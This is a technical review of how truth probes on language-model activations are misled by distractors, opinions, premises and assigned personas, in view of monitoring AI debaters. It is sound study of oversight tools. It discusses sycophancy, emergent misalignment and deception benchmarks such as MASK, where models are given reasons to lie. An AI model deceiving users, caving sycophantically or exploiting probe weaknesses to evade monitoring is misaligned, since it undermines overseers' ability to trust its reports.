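In the first experiment, each prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative and ended with an irrelevant word, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. On Chinchilla, all three unlabelled methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the prompts by the final word. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search did the same, some with 100% accuracy. Results on BoolQ were similar. On DBpedia, the topic remained prominent enough for principal component analysis and k-means to find it. The instruction-tuned T5 was less affected by the added words throughout.

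The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews, added "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers", and gave her verdict, which was chosen at random. It ended "What do you think? I think it is", followed by "positive" or "negative". The unlabelled methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. This happened after one statement of her opinion in Chinchilla and the original T5, and after about five in the instruction-tuned T5. In Chinchilla, it happened at every layer.

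This prompt makes the distractor unusually strong. If everyone copies Alice, the person who says "I think it is" will presumably copy her too, so her verdict is also the most likely next word. The probe may therefore be detecting what the speaker is about to say rather than Alice's opinion itself.

In the third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text that the probes scored. The prompt showed her sorting three other DBpedia texts by topic. She got the album right and both companies wrong, because she is an anti-capitalist and avoids the word "company". With Chinchilla, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, while doing well on the other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point. Principal component analysis and k-means stayed accurate, and the instruction-tuned T5 showed no effect.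 The contrast pair also ended with "Alice says", so her wrong answer was arguably the right way to complete the text.

The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had no distractor. It added an introduction in which Professor Smith is told to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The unlabelled methods were more accurate on Chinchilla with this introduction than without it. The instructions also helped without the professor, so the character wasn't necessary. The differences were less systematic on the other two models. A method that detects a model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such wording, and there is no principled way to choose a prompt.

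Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression trained with truth labels worked well in all their experiments, so truth could still be read from the activations even where the unlabelled methods found "Banana" or Alice's opinion. However, they measured the accuracy of logistic regression on its own training data, which overstates how well a probe with thousands of weights would do on new data.

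Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiments with a split between training and test data. These are average accuracies on Mistral-7B:

| Method | Random words | Alice's verdict | True or false, plain prompt | Same, with Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
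| Principal component analysis | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The labelled probe did well throughout, and the professor made no difference to it. But the replication also weakens the claim about Alice. Contrast-consistent search was close to chance on the reviews when she gave her verdict, yet only a few of its probes on Mistral predicted that verdict. The rest predicted neither her verdict nor the correct label, and accuracy on the reviews alone wouldn't distinguish the two groups. On other models, the probes often did follow Alice, though less strongly than in the original study. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the anti-capitalist result on any of the three models they tested.

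### How a distractor gets into a contrast pair

A random word such as "Banana" can affect these methods even though it ends both halves of a contrast pair. Subtracting one half from the other should cancel the word, but Laurito and colleagues explain that a model can also represent combinations of features, such as "the label is positive and the last word is Banana", which don't cancel.

Suppose the average difference between the "positive" and "negative" halves is **a** in Banana prompts and **b** in Shed prompts. Normalising over the whole dataset subtracts the overall average, ½(**a** + **b**), from every pair's difference. This leaves an average difference of ½(**a** − **b**) in the Banana prompts and −½(**a** − **b**) in the Shed prompts. The two groups therefore sit on opposite sides of zero along the direction **a** − **b**, which is the structure that contrast-consistent search rewards.

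To fix this, Laurito and colleagues cluster the pairs by the average of each pair's two activations, then normalise each cluster separately. This subtracts **a** from the Banana prompts and **b** from the Shed prompts, so no such remainder is left. It raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search to 0.77 in both distractor experiments. It didn't reduce the sensitivity to Professor Smith, and Laurito and colleagues note that it can't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character. It is therefore unlikely to remove the effect of an assigned side.

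### An opinion or a repeated word

Farquhar and colleagues add a caveat to their result with Alice. Her verdict and the end of the prompt each contain the word "positive" or "negative", so a probe that seems to predict her opinion may only detect whether the two words match.

Paraphrasing Alice's opinion would test whether the probe only matches words. The researcher trains the probe on the original prompts, freezes it, and applies it to prompts in which Alice expresses her view without the words "positive" or "negative". For instance, "Alice has already booked to see it again" could replace "Alice thinks it is positive", and "Alice walked out and asked for a refund" could replace the negative version. If the probe still predicts Alice's opinion, it has learned more than word matching. If its accuracy falls to chance, word matching is the likelier explanation, although the model might also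 have failed to interpret the paraphrase.

The two explanations predict opposite results when the opinion is negated. After "Alice doesn't think it is positive", a probe that detects matching words should favour "positive", while one that detects her opinion should favour "negative". The anti-capitalist experiment avoided the word-matching problem because Alice never gave her answer to the final item, but its result is the one that failed to replicate.

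Side swaps have the same weakness. If a researcher tells the model to defend "Toronto is in the United States" and then tests it on the same sentence, the score may rise because of the repetition. The researcher can reduce the overlap by rewording the test statement as "Toronto is an American city" and check whether the effect of the assigned side also shrinks.

### Premises that shouldn't affect a statement's truth

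Context that contains no opinion can also influence a probe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this by placing premises before a hypothesis and measuring how the probe's probability for the hypothesis changed. In one example, the premise is that four children are playing in water and the hypothesis is that they are wet. Each sentence ends by calling a statement "correct" or "incorrect", so changing that one word affirms or denies the statement.

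The experiments used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. The data came from SNLI (pairs of sentences about pictures) and EntailmentBank (school science questions). The probes were logistic regression, difference in means, contrast-consistent search and a new variant of it. All four, including the two trained with labels, made similar kinds of errors.

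The researchers first measured the premise effect, which is the change in the hypothesis's probability when an affirmed premise comes before it. They then expressed four kinds of error as multiples of this effect. In these invented examples, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.50 alone and 0.80 after a supporting premise, so the premise effect is 0.30:

| Score | What replaces the affirmed premise | What counts as an error | Example |
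|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | The same sentence with its content scrambled into random characters | Any change from 0.50 | 0.65 gives 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 |
| E2 | An unrelated premise | Any change from 0.50 | 0.44 gives 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2 |
| E3 | A denial of the premise | A change from 0.50 in the same direction as the affirmed premise caused | 0.60 gives 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 |
| E4 | A denial of the premise | Any difference from 0.80 | 0.60 gives 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |

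E3 and E4 are based on opposite assumptions, so no probe can score zero on both. E3 assumes that the model accepts whatever the text asserts, so denying that children are playing in water shouldn't make it more likely that they are wet. E4 assumes that the model ignores the assertion and relies on its own view of the premise, so affirming the premise should have the same effect as denying it.

On EntailmentBank with the smaller Llama model, the most accurate logistic-regression probe trained without premises had an E1 of 1.04 and an E2 of 0.90. Random characters therefore changed the probability it gave the hypothesis about as much as a real premise did, though not necessarily in a consistent direction. When the training data included premises, E1 dropped to 0.52 and E2 to 0.58.

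Much of that improvement comes from the denominator. Real premises raised the probability of hypotheses they supported from 0.50 to 0.78 with the first probe and to 0.92 with the second. Multiplying the scores by these increases suggests that random characters moved the first probe by about 0.29 and the second by about 0.22, while unrelated premises moved them by about 0.25 and 0.24. These estimates are rough because the scores are averages of ratios. Training with premises mostly made the probe respond more to relevant text and did much less to make it ignore irrelevant text.

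Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe both beat chance and ignored the premises. On EntailmentBank, the probes had low E3 and high E4, so they treated premises largely as stated. Instruction tuning strengthened this tendency in OLMo's later layers. If newer chat models behave the same way, a debater's activations may represent an opponent's assertion as true even when the model would reject it if asked.

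In their last experiment, a causal one, they took premises that the text affirmed and moved their activations towards "false" along a probe's direction, in layers 8 to 14 of the larger Llama model. Hypotheses that followed from the premises then became less probable, and hypotheses that contradicted them became more probable, by at most about ten percentage points. The model apparently uses these directions when it works out what follows from a text. A change in a probe's score after a new claim may therefore reflect inference by the model rather than a fault in the probe.

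In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared relevant context with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to passages that belonged to other statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, text that contradicted the model's knowledge rotated what they call the truth vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. But with legal documents, and in the two smaller of their four models, irrelevant text often rotated the vector at least as far as relevant context did.

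But their truth vector may not represent truth. For each statement, they told the model to support it in one prompt and to refute it in another, then subtracted one activation from the other. The true/false label only sets the order of subtraction, which is the same with and without context, so reversing every label would leave the angles unchanged. The rotation could equally be in how the model represents its instruction to support or refute.

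### Labelled probes and newer distractors

Logistic regression did well for Farquhar and colleagues partly because its training data contained the distractor. When Alice is right half the time, a probe that relies on her opinion gets half its training labels wrong, so training shifts it towards other features. Truth probes used on debates have usually not been trained on data with such a distractor.

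Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a probe of this kind. They trained it on labelled statements from Marks and Tegmark about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to solutions to school maths problems. Each problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Other versions added punctuation to one solution or changed its tense.

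The model was Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. The character's agreement was the most prominent of the three distractors, and the most prominent distractors hurt performance most. Across the whole set of challenges, which also included unbalanced training data and questions without an answer, every existing method, including the labelled probe, did significantly worse than on ordinary datasets. So the good results of labelled probes on Alice's verdict don't carry over to probes trained elsewhere.

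In another of their tests, each political statement had separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Most methods found the political leaning even when the prompt asked about correctness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a related limit for a method that searches for a consistent set of labels. The method did no better than guessing when the intended concept was a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model wouldn't naturally use.

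Irrelevant changes in wording don't always disrupt a probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the truth direction in medical questions largely survived a change of register, but that negation and a change of dataset caused failures. Some evidence also suggests that truth and deference are separable. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering Gemma-3 along a truthful direction made its answers more accurate but hardly stopped it from giving in to a user who disagreed, while steering along a separate sycophancy direction did stop it.

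A probe can fail even when the truth is present in the activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a labelled probe failed because its training data didn't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. Adding labelled examples from a context where the two could be distinguished let a new probe recover the truth perfectly in the final layer, though only on one task and with a larger training set.

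### The opponent, the judge and the bystander

A debate contains opinions from several people or models, any of which could act as a distractor, and some sources influence models more than others. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took exam questions that four frontier models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, varying only the source of the claim. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source. The more accurate the prompt said a source had been in the past, the more often the models followed it.

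These are changes in the models' answers, not in a probe's readings. They matter for probes because a claim that changes the model's answer may also have changed its belief, and then a good probe's reading should change too. A researcher can check this by asking the question with the opinion present and no side assigned. The researcher can also make the opinion worthless as evidence, for example by explaining that Sam chose an answer by tossing a coin. If the probe's reading still changes, the cause is probably the text and not a reasonable change of belief.

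The opponent's claim is the hardest distractor to isolate. When a question has two answers, the opponent always defends the one the model doesn't, so swapping the model's side also changes the opponent's claim. In a debate, the measured effect of the assigned side therefore includes the effect of hearing someone defend the other answer. Consultancy avoids this problem because it has no opponent. In a debate, the researcher can add a third answer. If the model defends the United States in two runs while the opponent defends Canada in one and Mexico in the other, the change in Canada's score shows the effect of the opponent's support for it.

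The judge's stated view can vary independently of the assigned side only if the researcher writes it, because a real judge's opinion after the first round depends on the speeches, and so probably on the truth. The debater has to convince the judge, which might give the judge's view extra weight. Shapira and colleagues found little sign of such an effect on factual questions, since models followed a user's false claim about equally often whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. But on moral and opinion questions, Carro and colleagues found that models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. Attributing the same sentence to the judge in one run and to a bystander in another would show whether the judge's role affects the probe's output.

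A bystander's opinion is the least confounded distractor, because the bystander neither competes with the model nor decides who wins. Its effect may be small for the same reason. The effect may also vary widely between models, since Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion on 21% of Shapira and colleagues' questions and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 78%.

### Crossing truth, side and bystander

Combining a bystander's opinion with a side swap takes four runs per question, since the model defends each answer in turn and the bystander backs each answer in turn. Every run gives a score for both answers, which makes eight scores. These are invented scores for the Toronto question:

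| Answer scored | Does the model defend it? | Does the bystander back it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (true) | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Canada (true) | Yes | No | 4 |
| Canada (true) | No | Yes | 2 |
| Canada (true) | No | No | 0 |
| United States (false) | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| United States (false) | Yes | No | −1 |
| United States (false) | No | Yes | −3 |
| United States (false) | No | No | −5 |

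The table lists the two scores from each run in separate halves. When the model defends the United States and the bystander also backs it, Canada scores 0 and the United States scores 1, so the margin (Canada minus the United States) is −1. If the bystander backs Canada instead, the margin is 3. When the model defends Canada, the margin is 11 with the bystander's support and 7 without it. The probe ranks the wrong answer higher only when the model is assigned the false side and the bystander also backs it.

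Each contrast compares the average of four scores with the average of the other four, or asks whether one factor changes the effect of another:

| Contrast | Calculation | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Truth effect | True answers minus false answers: 3 − (−2) = 5 | How far the probe tracks the truth, with side and opinion balanced |
| Side effect | Defended minus undefended: 2.5 − (−1.5) = 4 | The effect of the model's assignment, apart from the bystander's support |
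| Bystander effect | Backed minus not backed: 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 | The effect of someone in the prompt endorsing an answer that the model may or may not have to defend |
| Side and bystander | Bystander effect on defended answers minus that on undefended ones: 2 − 2 = 0 | Whether an opinion counts for more when it supports the model's own case |
| Truth and bystander | Bystander effect on true answers minus that on false ones: 2 − 2 = 0 | Whether an opinion counts for more when it is correct |
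| Truth and side | Side effect on true answers minus that on false ones: 4 − 4 = 0 | Whether arguing raises the score of a true answer more than that of a false one |

If the side effect and the bystander effect are about equal, the probe may be responding to any endorsement in the prompt, and the side swap isn't evidence of an effect specific to arguing. If the side effect is much larger, as here, being told to defend an answer has an effect beyond that of a bystander's opinion. This comparison is fair only if the wording is similar, because an assignment that quotes the answer three times will probably have more effect than a bystander who mentions it once, regardless of their roles.

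The margins alone aren't enough, just as in a plain side swap, because the last three contrasts cancel out of them. For example, if agreement between the model's side and the bystander lowered both answers' scores by 3, all four margins would stay the same.

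## Separating what a persona endorses from what the model holds true

If a probe still scores the assigned answer higher after a researcher has accounted for bystanders and repeated words, there are three possible explanations. Arguing for the answer may have changed the model's belief. The probe may register what the model's current role endorses. Or it may register what is true according to the text so far, as it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lives in Baker Street.

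Historical characters are useful for separating these, because their beliefs cover much more than one assigned answer. In 1882, the year Charles Darwin died, physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that they thought carried light waves. Suppose a model plays Darwin and the probe's score for "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" goes up. A researcher can then change the prompt in ways for which the explanations predict different results:

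| Change to the prompt | If the model's belief has changed | If the probe reads the role's endorsement | If the probe reads truth within the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the role-play, then ask whether the aether exists | The model says yes, and the score stays high | The model says no, and the score falls | The model says no, but the score may stay high while the old text is in view |
| Supply a Victorian encyclopaedia entry on the aether, and have the model play a modern physicist | The score depends on whether the entry persuades the model | The score stays low | The score rises |
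| Outside the role, set a practical problem whose solution depends on the aether | The model relies on the aether | The model ignores it | The model ignores it |

### Fifteen characters and their outdated beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues ran the fullest experiment with such characters, working mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeating the main tests on Qwen 3 8B. Ten of their 15 characters were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer, which reduce the influence of any one biography.

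For each character, a language model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. The four most important categories cross present-day truth with the character's endorsement:

| | The character would endorse it | The character would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Period belief, such as the aether | Rejected falsehood, on a related topic |
| True today | Accepted truth | Rejected truth, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s |

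Half the statements in the main categories concern the character's field, and half concern general knowledge of the period. The main comparison is between period beliefs and rejected falsehoods. Both are false today, so a probe that tracks only modern truth should score them about equally, and the scores were close to equal when the prompt included no character. If the scores differ when the model plays a character, the difference is related to what the character would endorse.

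Sturgeon and colleagues gave the models these characters in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the first person supplied biographical facts without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training began with a short written constitution for the character. It trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its own, then to describe itself as the character.

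They compared the results with a third kind of fine-tuning, which used bad medical advice instead of historical characters. Training a model on narrow harmful data like this can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

The prompts did change Llama's behaviour. When asked about its name, birthplace, period and similar details, Llama identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning. With 32 biographical facts it did so only half the time, usually for the more famous characters. Its answers to open-ended questions about its outlook also sounded like the character, though less strongly with a prompt than after fine-tuning.

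### Raw gaps and calibrated lifts

The effect on the probe looks large or small depending on the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues measure what they call a protection gap:

protection gap = change in the score of period beliefs − change in the score of rejected falsehoods

At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the raw scores of period beliefs by 0.91 and those of rejected falsehoods by 1.88, a gap of −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. The gap is positive because the scores of period beliefs fell less, not because the probe began to score those beliefs as true.

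Accepted truths fell by 1.61 under the same prompt, also more than period beliefs did, so the gap between the character's true and false beliefs shrank by 0.70. A comparison between two kinds of falsehood can't show this, so the scores of accepted truths are worth reporting too.

These are the raw gaps for Llama at layer 56, where the probe works much better on text in a chat format:

| Method | Raw protection gap | Characters with a positive gap |
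|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical facts | +0.46 | 15 of 15 |
| System prompt | +0.86 | 15 of 15 |
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.93 | 15 of 15 |
| Open Character Training | +0.56 | 14 of 15 |

The researchers tested the persona-fine-tuned models with the character's system prompt still in place, so the fine-tuning added little to the prompt's effect.

The changes look much smaller on the calibrated scale, where 0 is an average false statement and 1 is an average true one. For Qwen at layer 24, the protection gap from a system prompt was 0.033, and it was positive for only 9 of the 15 characters.

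For Llama, the system prompt's raw gap of 0.86 corresponds to roughly 0.06 on the calibrated scale, or 6% of the distance from false to true. This estimate is based on Open Character Training's gap at layer 56, which was 0.56 in raw units and 0.04 on the calibrated scale when read with the original model's probe. It assumes that both figures come from that probe.

The calibrated figures for the fine-tuned Llama models need some care, because they don't all measure the same thing:

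| Fine-tuning | Calibrated figure | What it measures | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Rise in period beliefs | 56, by the paper's stated convention |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | Rise in period beliefs relative to rejected falsehoods | 30 |
| Open Character Training | +0.201 | The same | 56 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Rise in falsehoods that deny atrocities or praise those responsible | 56 |

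Sturgeon and colleagues compare the +0.124 directly with the +0.05 and the +0.28, although the +0.124 is a difference between two categories at another layer. Their ordering seems to hold under a fairer comparison. Measured as a difference between categories at layer 56, persona fine-tuning's effect was within 0.04 of zero, compared with 0.201 for Open Character Training. Emergent misalignment raised ordinary factual falsehoods by only 0.01, so subtracting that barely changes its figure.

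After persona fine-tuning, period beliefs scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale and accepted truths scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised period beliefs by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38. The probe therefore scored these once respectable ideas well above ordinary falsehoods even before fine-tuning.

### Other people's biographies

To find out how much of the effect came from the particular character, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced its biographical facts with other text in the same question-and-answer format. One version drew the facts at random from the other 14 characters. Two more used encyclopaedic facts about neutral subjects such as Antarctica, either copied from Wikipedia or generated in its style. These are the raw protection gaps:

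| Text before the statement | Llama, layer 30 | Qwen, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| The character's own facts | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Facts from other characters | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Facts copied from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Generated Wikipedia-style facts | +0.33 | −2.24 |

On Llama, mixed facts from other people's lives produced about three-quarters of the gap, and facts about topics such as Antarctica produced around 40%. The controls therefore reproduced a good deal of the effect on this model, although the paper's main text describes them as not reproducing it. Most of the other characters also lived long ago, so a mixture of their biographies may be enough to suggest that the speaker belongs to the past, with the specific person adding a little more.

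On Qwen, only the matching facts produced a positive gap, which fits a character-specific effect better. But the generated facts moved the gap by 2.24 in the other direction, almost twice as far as the character's own facts did. If irrelevant text can shift the gap that far, a gap in raw scores is weak evidence about a persona unless it is compared with a control of the same kind.

Layer 30 of Llama is one of the layers where the probe performs at chance in the chat format, so the control figures from that layer may reflect some other difference between period beliefs and rejected falsehoods. A repeat at layer 56 would be more convincing.

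### Whether endorsement and truth share a direction

A probe might show a protection gap because it partly measures endorsement. To check, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to tell period beliefs from rejected falsehoods. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, which is closer to zero than is typical for two random directions (about 0.023 in magnitude). The truth probe evidently doesn't rely on whatever distinguishes the two lists of statements.

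It is less clear that the other probe found endorsement. Under the writing instructions, period beliefs were to be superseded theories and misconceptions of the time, while rejected falsehoods were to be invented historical events, wrong facts and already debunked myths. A probe could separate the lists by detecting obsolete science, whichever character the model was playing. In a later check, Sturgeon and colleagues themselves treat this direction as a topic direction.

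A better test would keep the sentence the same and change the role. The researcher would record the model's activations on the aether statement while it plays Darwin and again while it plays a modern physicist, then subtract one from the other. Averaging this difference over many sentences, with endorsing and rejecting roles assigned in a balanced way, would give a direction for what the current role endorses. Its overlap with the truth direction would correspond to the effect of the assigned side in a debate.

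The scores of true statements are further evidence that the probe doesn't measure only endorsement. If it did, giving the model a character should lower the scores of truths that character would reject. At layer 30, accepted truths scored 0.24 above rejected truths with no character, and 0.21 below them when a system prompt assigned one. This change was opposite to the predicted direction, and neither difference was significantly different from zero. Assigning the character through biographical facts or persona fine-tuning didn't produce the expected drop either. This comparison is weaker than the one between falsehoods because the two sets of truths weren't matched by topic.

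Open Character Training lowered the scores of rejected truths on Llama by 0.146 relative to accepted ones on the calibrated scale. The drop appeared only with a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model. But the model's behaviour had changed in the same direction, since it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model did. When the researchers removed the supposed endorsement direction from the activations, 61% of the protection gap remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen. At least part of the change from this training therefore doesn't depend on the difference between the lists.

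### Challenging what the model has said

Sturgeon and colleagues used two behavioural tests to see how committed the models were to their false claims. In the challenge test, they inserted a claim into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, followed by the user message "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether the model's next reply defended the claim, withdrew it or hedged.

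In the generalisation test, the answer to the follow-up question depended on the claim. For instance, if the model had said that bad air causes cholera, a researcher could ask how a town should stop an outbreak. Advice to clean the water supply would suggest that the model wasn't reasoning from its earlier claim.

These are the results for Llama:

| Fine-tuning | Defends a false claim when challenged | Reasons from the false claim |
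|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

The model defended the claim even less often with prompts or biographical facts than with persona fine-tuning. It often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character, so the low rates aren't only due to the challenge ending the role-play.

The persona fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of accepted truths, compared with 14.2% of period beliefs and 0.5% of rejected falsehoods. Good acting could explain why a model backs down, since Darwin's prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and a modest naturalist might well give way to experts. But a historical character would have been about as sure of its period beliefs as of its accepted truths, so the 51-point difference between the two presumably comes from modern knowledge that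 the model has and the character lacked.

Endorsement also has an effect, since the models defended period beliefs 14 points more often than rejected falsehoods. In debate terms, truth and role both affect whether the model defends a claim, and truth has the larger effect after persona fine-tuning. Role matters much more after Open Character Training, with those models defending 62% of period beliefs and 13.5% of rejected falsehoods.

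The figures for emergent misalignment are harder to interpret. They cover 390 falsehoods on 13 topics, including harmless facts on which the probe's readings hardly changed, and the defence rates were high throughout. The model defended only 35% of true statements, so a general tendency to defend any statement doesn't explain those rates. But the challenge test evidently measures something that can change without the truth probe's readings changing.

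The challenge test also suits a role-play better than a debate. A debater has been told to defend its claim under challenge, so a high rate of defending it would show that the model follows instructions. A researcher would learn more by asking a question after the assignment has ended whose connection to the debate isn't obvious. For example, a model that has argued that Toronto is in the United States could be asked which currency a visitor to Toronto should bring.

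Across the persona fine-tuned models, a statement's probe score weakly predicted whether the model would defend it. The average correlation within a character was 0.21, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation. The models defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below the mean and about 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. The correlation was positive for 14 of the 15 characters.

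Some statements may be more plausible than others, which would raise both their scores and the models' willingness to defend them. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the change in each score from fine-tuning, and the correlation was still 0.15. These scores also came from layer 30. The correlation shows that the scores contain something relevant to behaviour, but calling that the model's judgement of truth would require the same result at a layer where the probe works.

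### Why conversations reversed another probe

With a character in the prompt, the calibrated readings of Sturgeon and colleagues' probe barely moved. Yet Lampinen and colleagues found that conversations about consciousness and chakras reversed theirs. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
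| Context | A character description or biographical facts | A conversation about the disputed claims |
| What the probe scores | Short statements about the world | Yes/no answers, some to questions about "you" |
| Probe training | True and false statements in plain text | Right and wrong answers in a chat format |
| Reading position | Last token of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn |
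| Main comparison | Two kinds of falsehood | True and false answers to the same question |

The reading position is a plausible explanation. "Yes" in the model's turn commits the model's character to an answer, but a statement in the user's turn doesn't, because the character didn't say it. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they moved the statements into the model's turn. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the appendix they cite for the check gives no figures, and reading at the end of a statement is still different from reading at a one-word answer.

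How the probes are trained may matter more. A probe fitted on an assistant's answers could learn which answer the speaker ought to give, whereas one fitted on plain statements learns from text that no particular speaker asserts. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, but these didn't prevent the reversals. Apparently, making a probe robust to one instruction that reverses the model's answers doesn't make it robust to a role.

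The most important difference is probably whether the prompt discusses the statements being tested. A prompt that describes Darwin doesn't argue for the aether, and may not mention it. The conversations that reversed the other probe's readings discussed the claims that the researchers tested, while readings on generic facts stayed about the same. The statements about the aether and similar subjects may resemble those generic facts more than the disputed claims.

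Some of the questions also changed meaning with the role. "Do you experience qualia?" is about whoever is answering, so "yes" could be correct for a conscious character and incorrect for Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues avoided first-person statements, and whether the aether exists doesn't depend on the model's role. The change in meaning explains the chakras conversation less well, unless those questions were also mainly about the model.

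The main comparisons could make similar changes look different. The protection gap compares two false statements on related topics, so it can't show whether the model ranks a period belief above its denial. Lampinen and colleagues compared both answers to each question, so they could see such a reversal directly. In their consciousness conversation, the scores of all the answers also shifted towards "non-factual", much as Sturgeon and colleagues' raw scores fell for every category, but a margin between two scores removes the shift they share.

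Researchers could test these explanations by running each probe on the other's material. After the Darwin prompt, they could ask "Does the aether exist?" and score "Yes" and "No" with the probe trained on answers. After the chakras conversation, they could use the plain-text probe to score a statement about chakras and its denial. Adding a conversation in which Darwin argues at length for the aether would show how much the scores depend on discussing the claim.

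The conversations are a more worrying precedent for debates than the character descriptions, because both debaters spend several rounds on one disputed answer. The small effect of a character description is weak evidence about what happens when the text argues directly for the claim that the probe has to score.

The direction that represents truth could also change with the context, in which case a fixed probe would mislead even if the model's belief stayed the same. Lampinen and colleagues found some evidence of this in a separate test, where they shifted Gemma's activations just before it answered, along a direction that normally made "yes" more likely. The shift still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but it made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. These activations come from a different position than the main probe's, so the result doesn't explain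 the reversals by itself.

Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction. On Llama, the directions before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for Open Character Training. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model but kept the original for prompts, which leave the model's weights unchanged. A researcher who suspects that a prompt has rotated the direction could refit the probe under that prompt, using facts unrelated to the role, and check whether the readings on the disputed claim change.

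### Whether a prompt changes belief or only speech

All this assumes that there is a belief to find. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that existing probes can identify one. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones are usually also commonly believed and found in textbooks. A probe could learn either of these properties instead of truth and still do very well on its test set.

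Period beliefs test this possibility well because people once commonly believed them and textbooks contained them. Their starting score of about 0.38 could mean that the probe responds partly to familiarity or respectability. It could also mean that the model is less certain about old scientific theories than about whether Paris is in Japan.

Levinstein and Herrmann worry that everything in a prompt can affect a model's answer, so no wording can reveal what the model "really" thinks independently of context. They don't conclude that models lack beliefs, because keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. They regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

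Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, so researchers can't assume a model is lying when it contradicts an earlier answer. They told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When a user then said "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself, Gemini usually still claimed to be Qwen. It gave up the claim only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts similar to jailbreaks.

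When the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same request did end the role-play. It also nearly always worked with characters from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret agent who must reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a stage direction in which the agent snaps to attention before speaking, which suggests the model was treating the prompt as fiction. Smith and colleagues suspect that models adopt plausible prompts as beliefs and act out implausible ones.

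Gemini's persistence looks more like a belief than a performance, but identity may be a special case. A model has little evidence about which company trained it beyond its training and its instructions, and developers routinely supply that information in system prompts. It has much better evidence about where Toronto is. An instruction to defend an answer in a debate is also more like "pretend" than a plain assertion, since it openly separates arguing for the answer from accepting it. If this is right, a debater should return to its default answer when someone tells it that the debate is over, which researchers can easily check.

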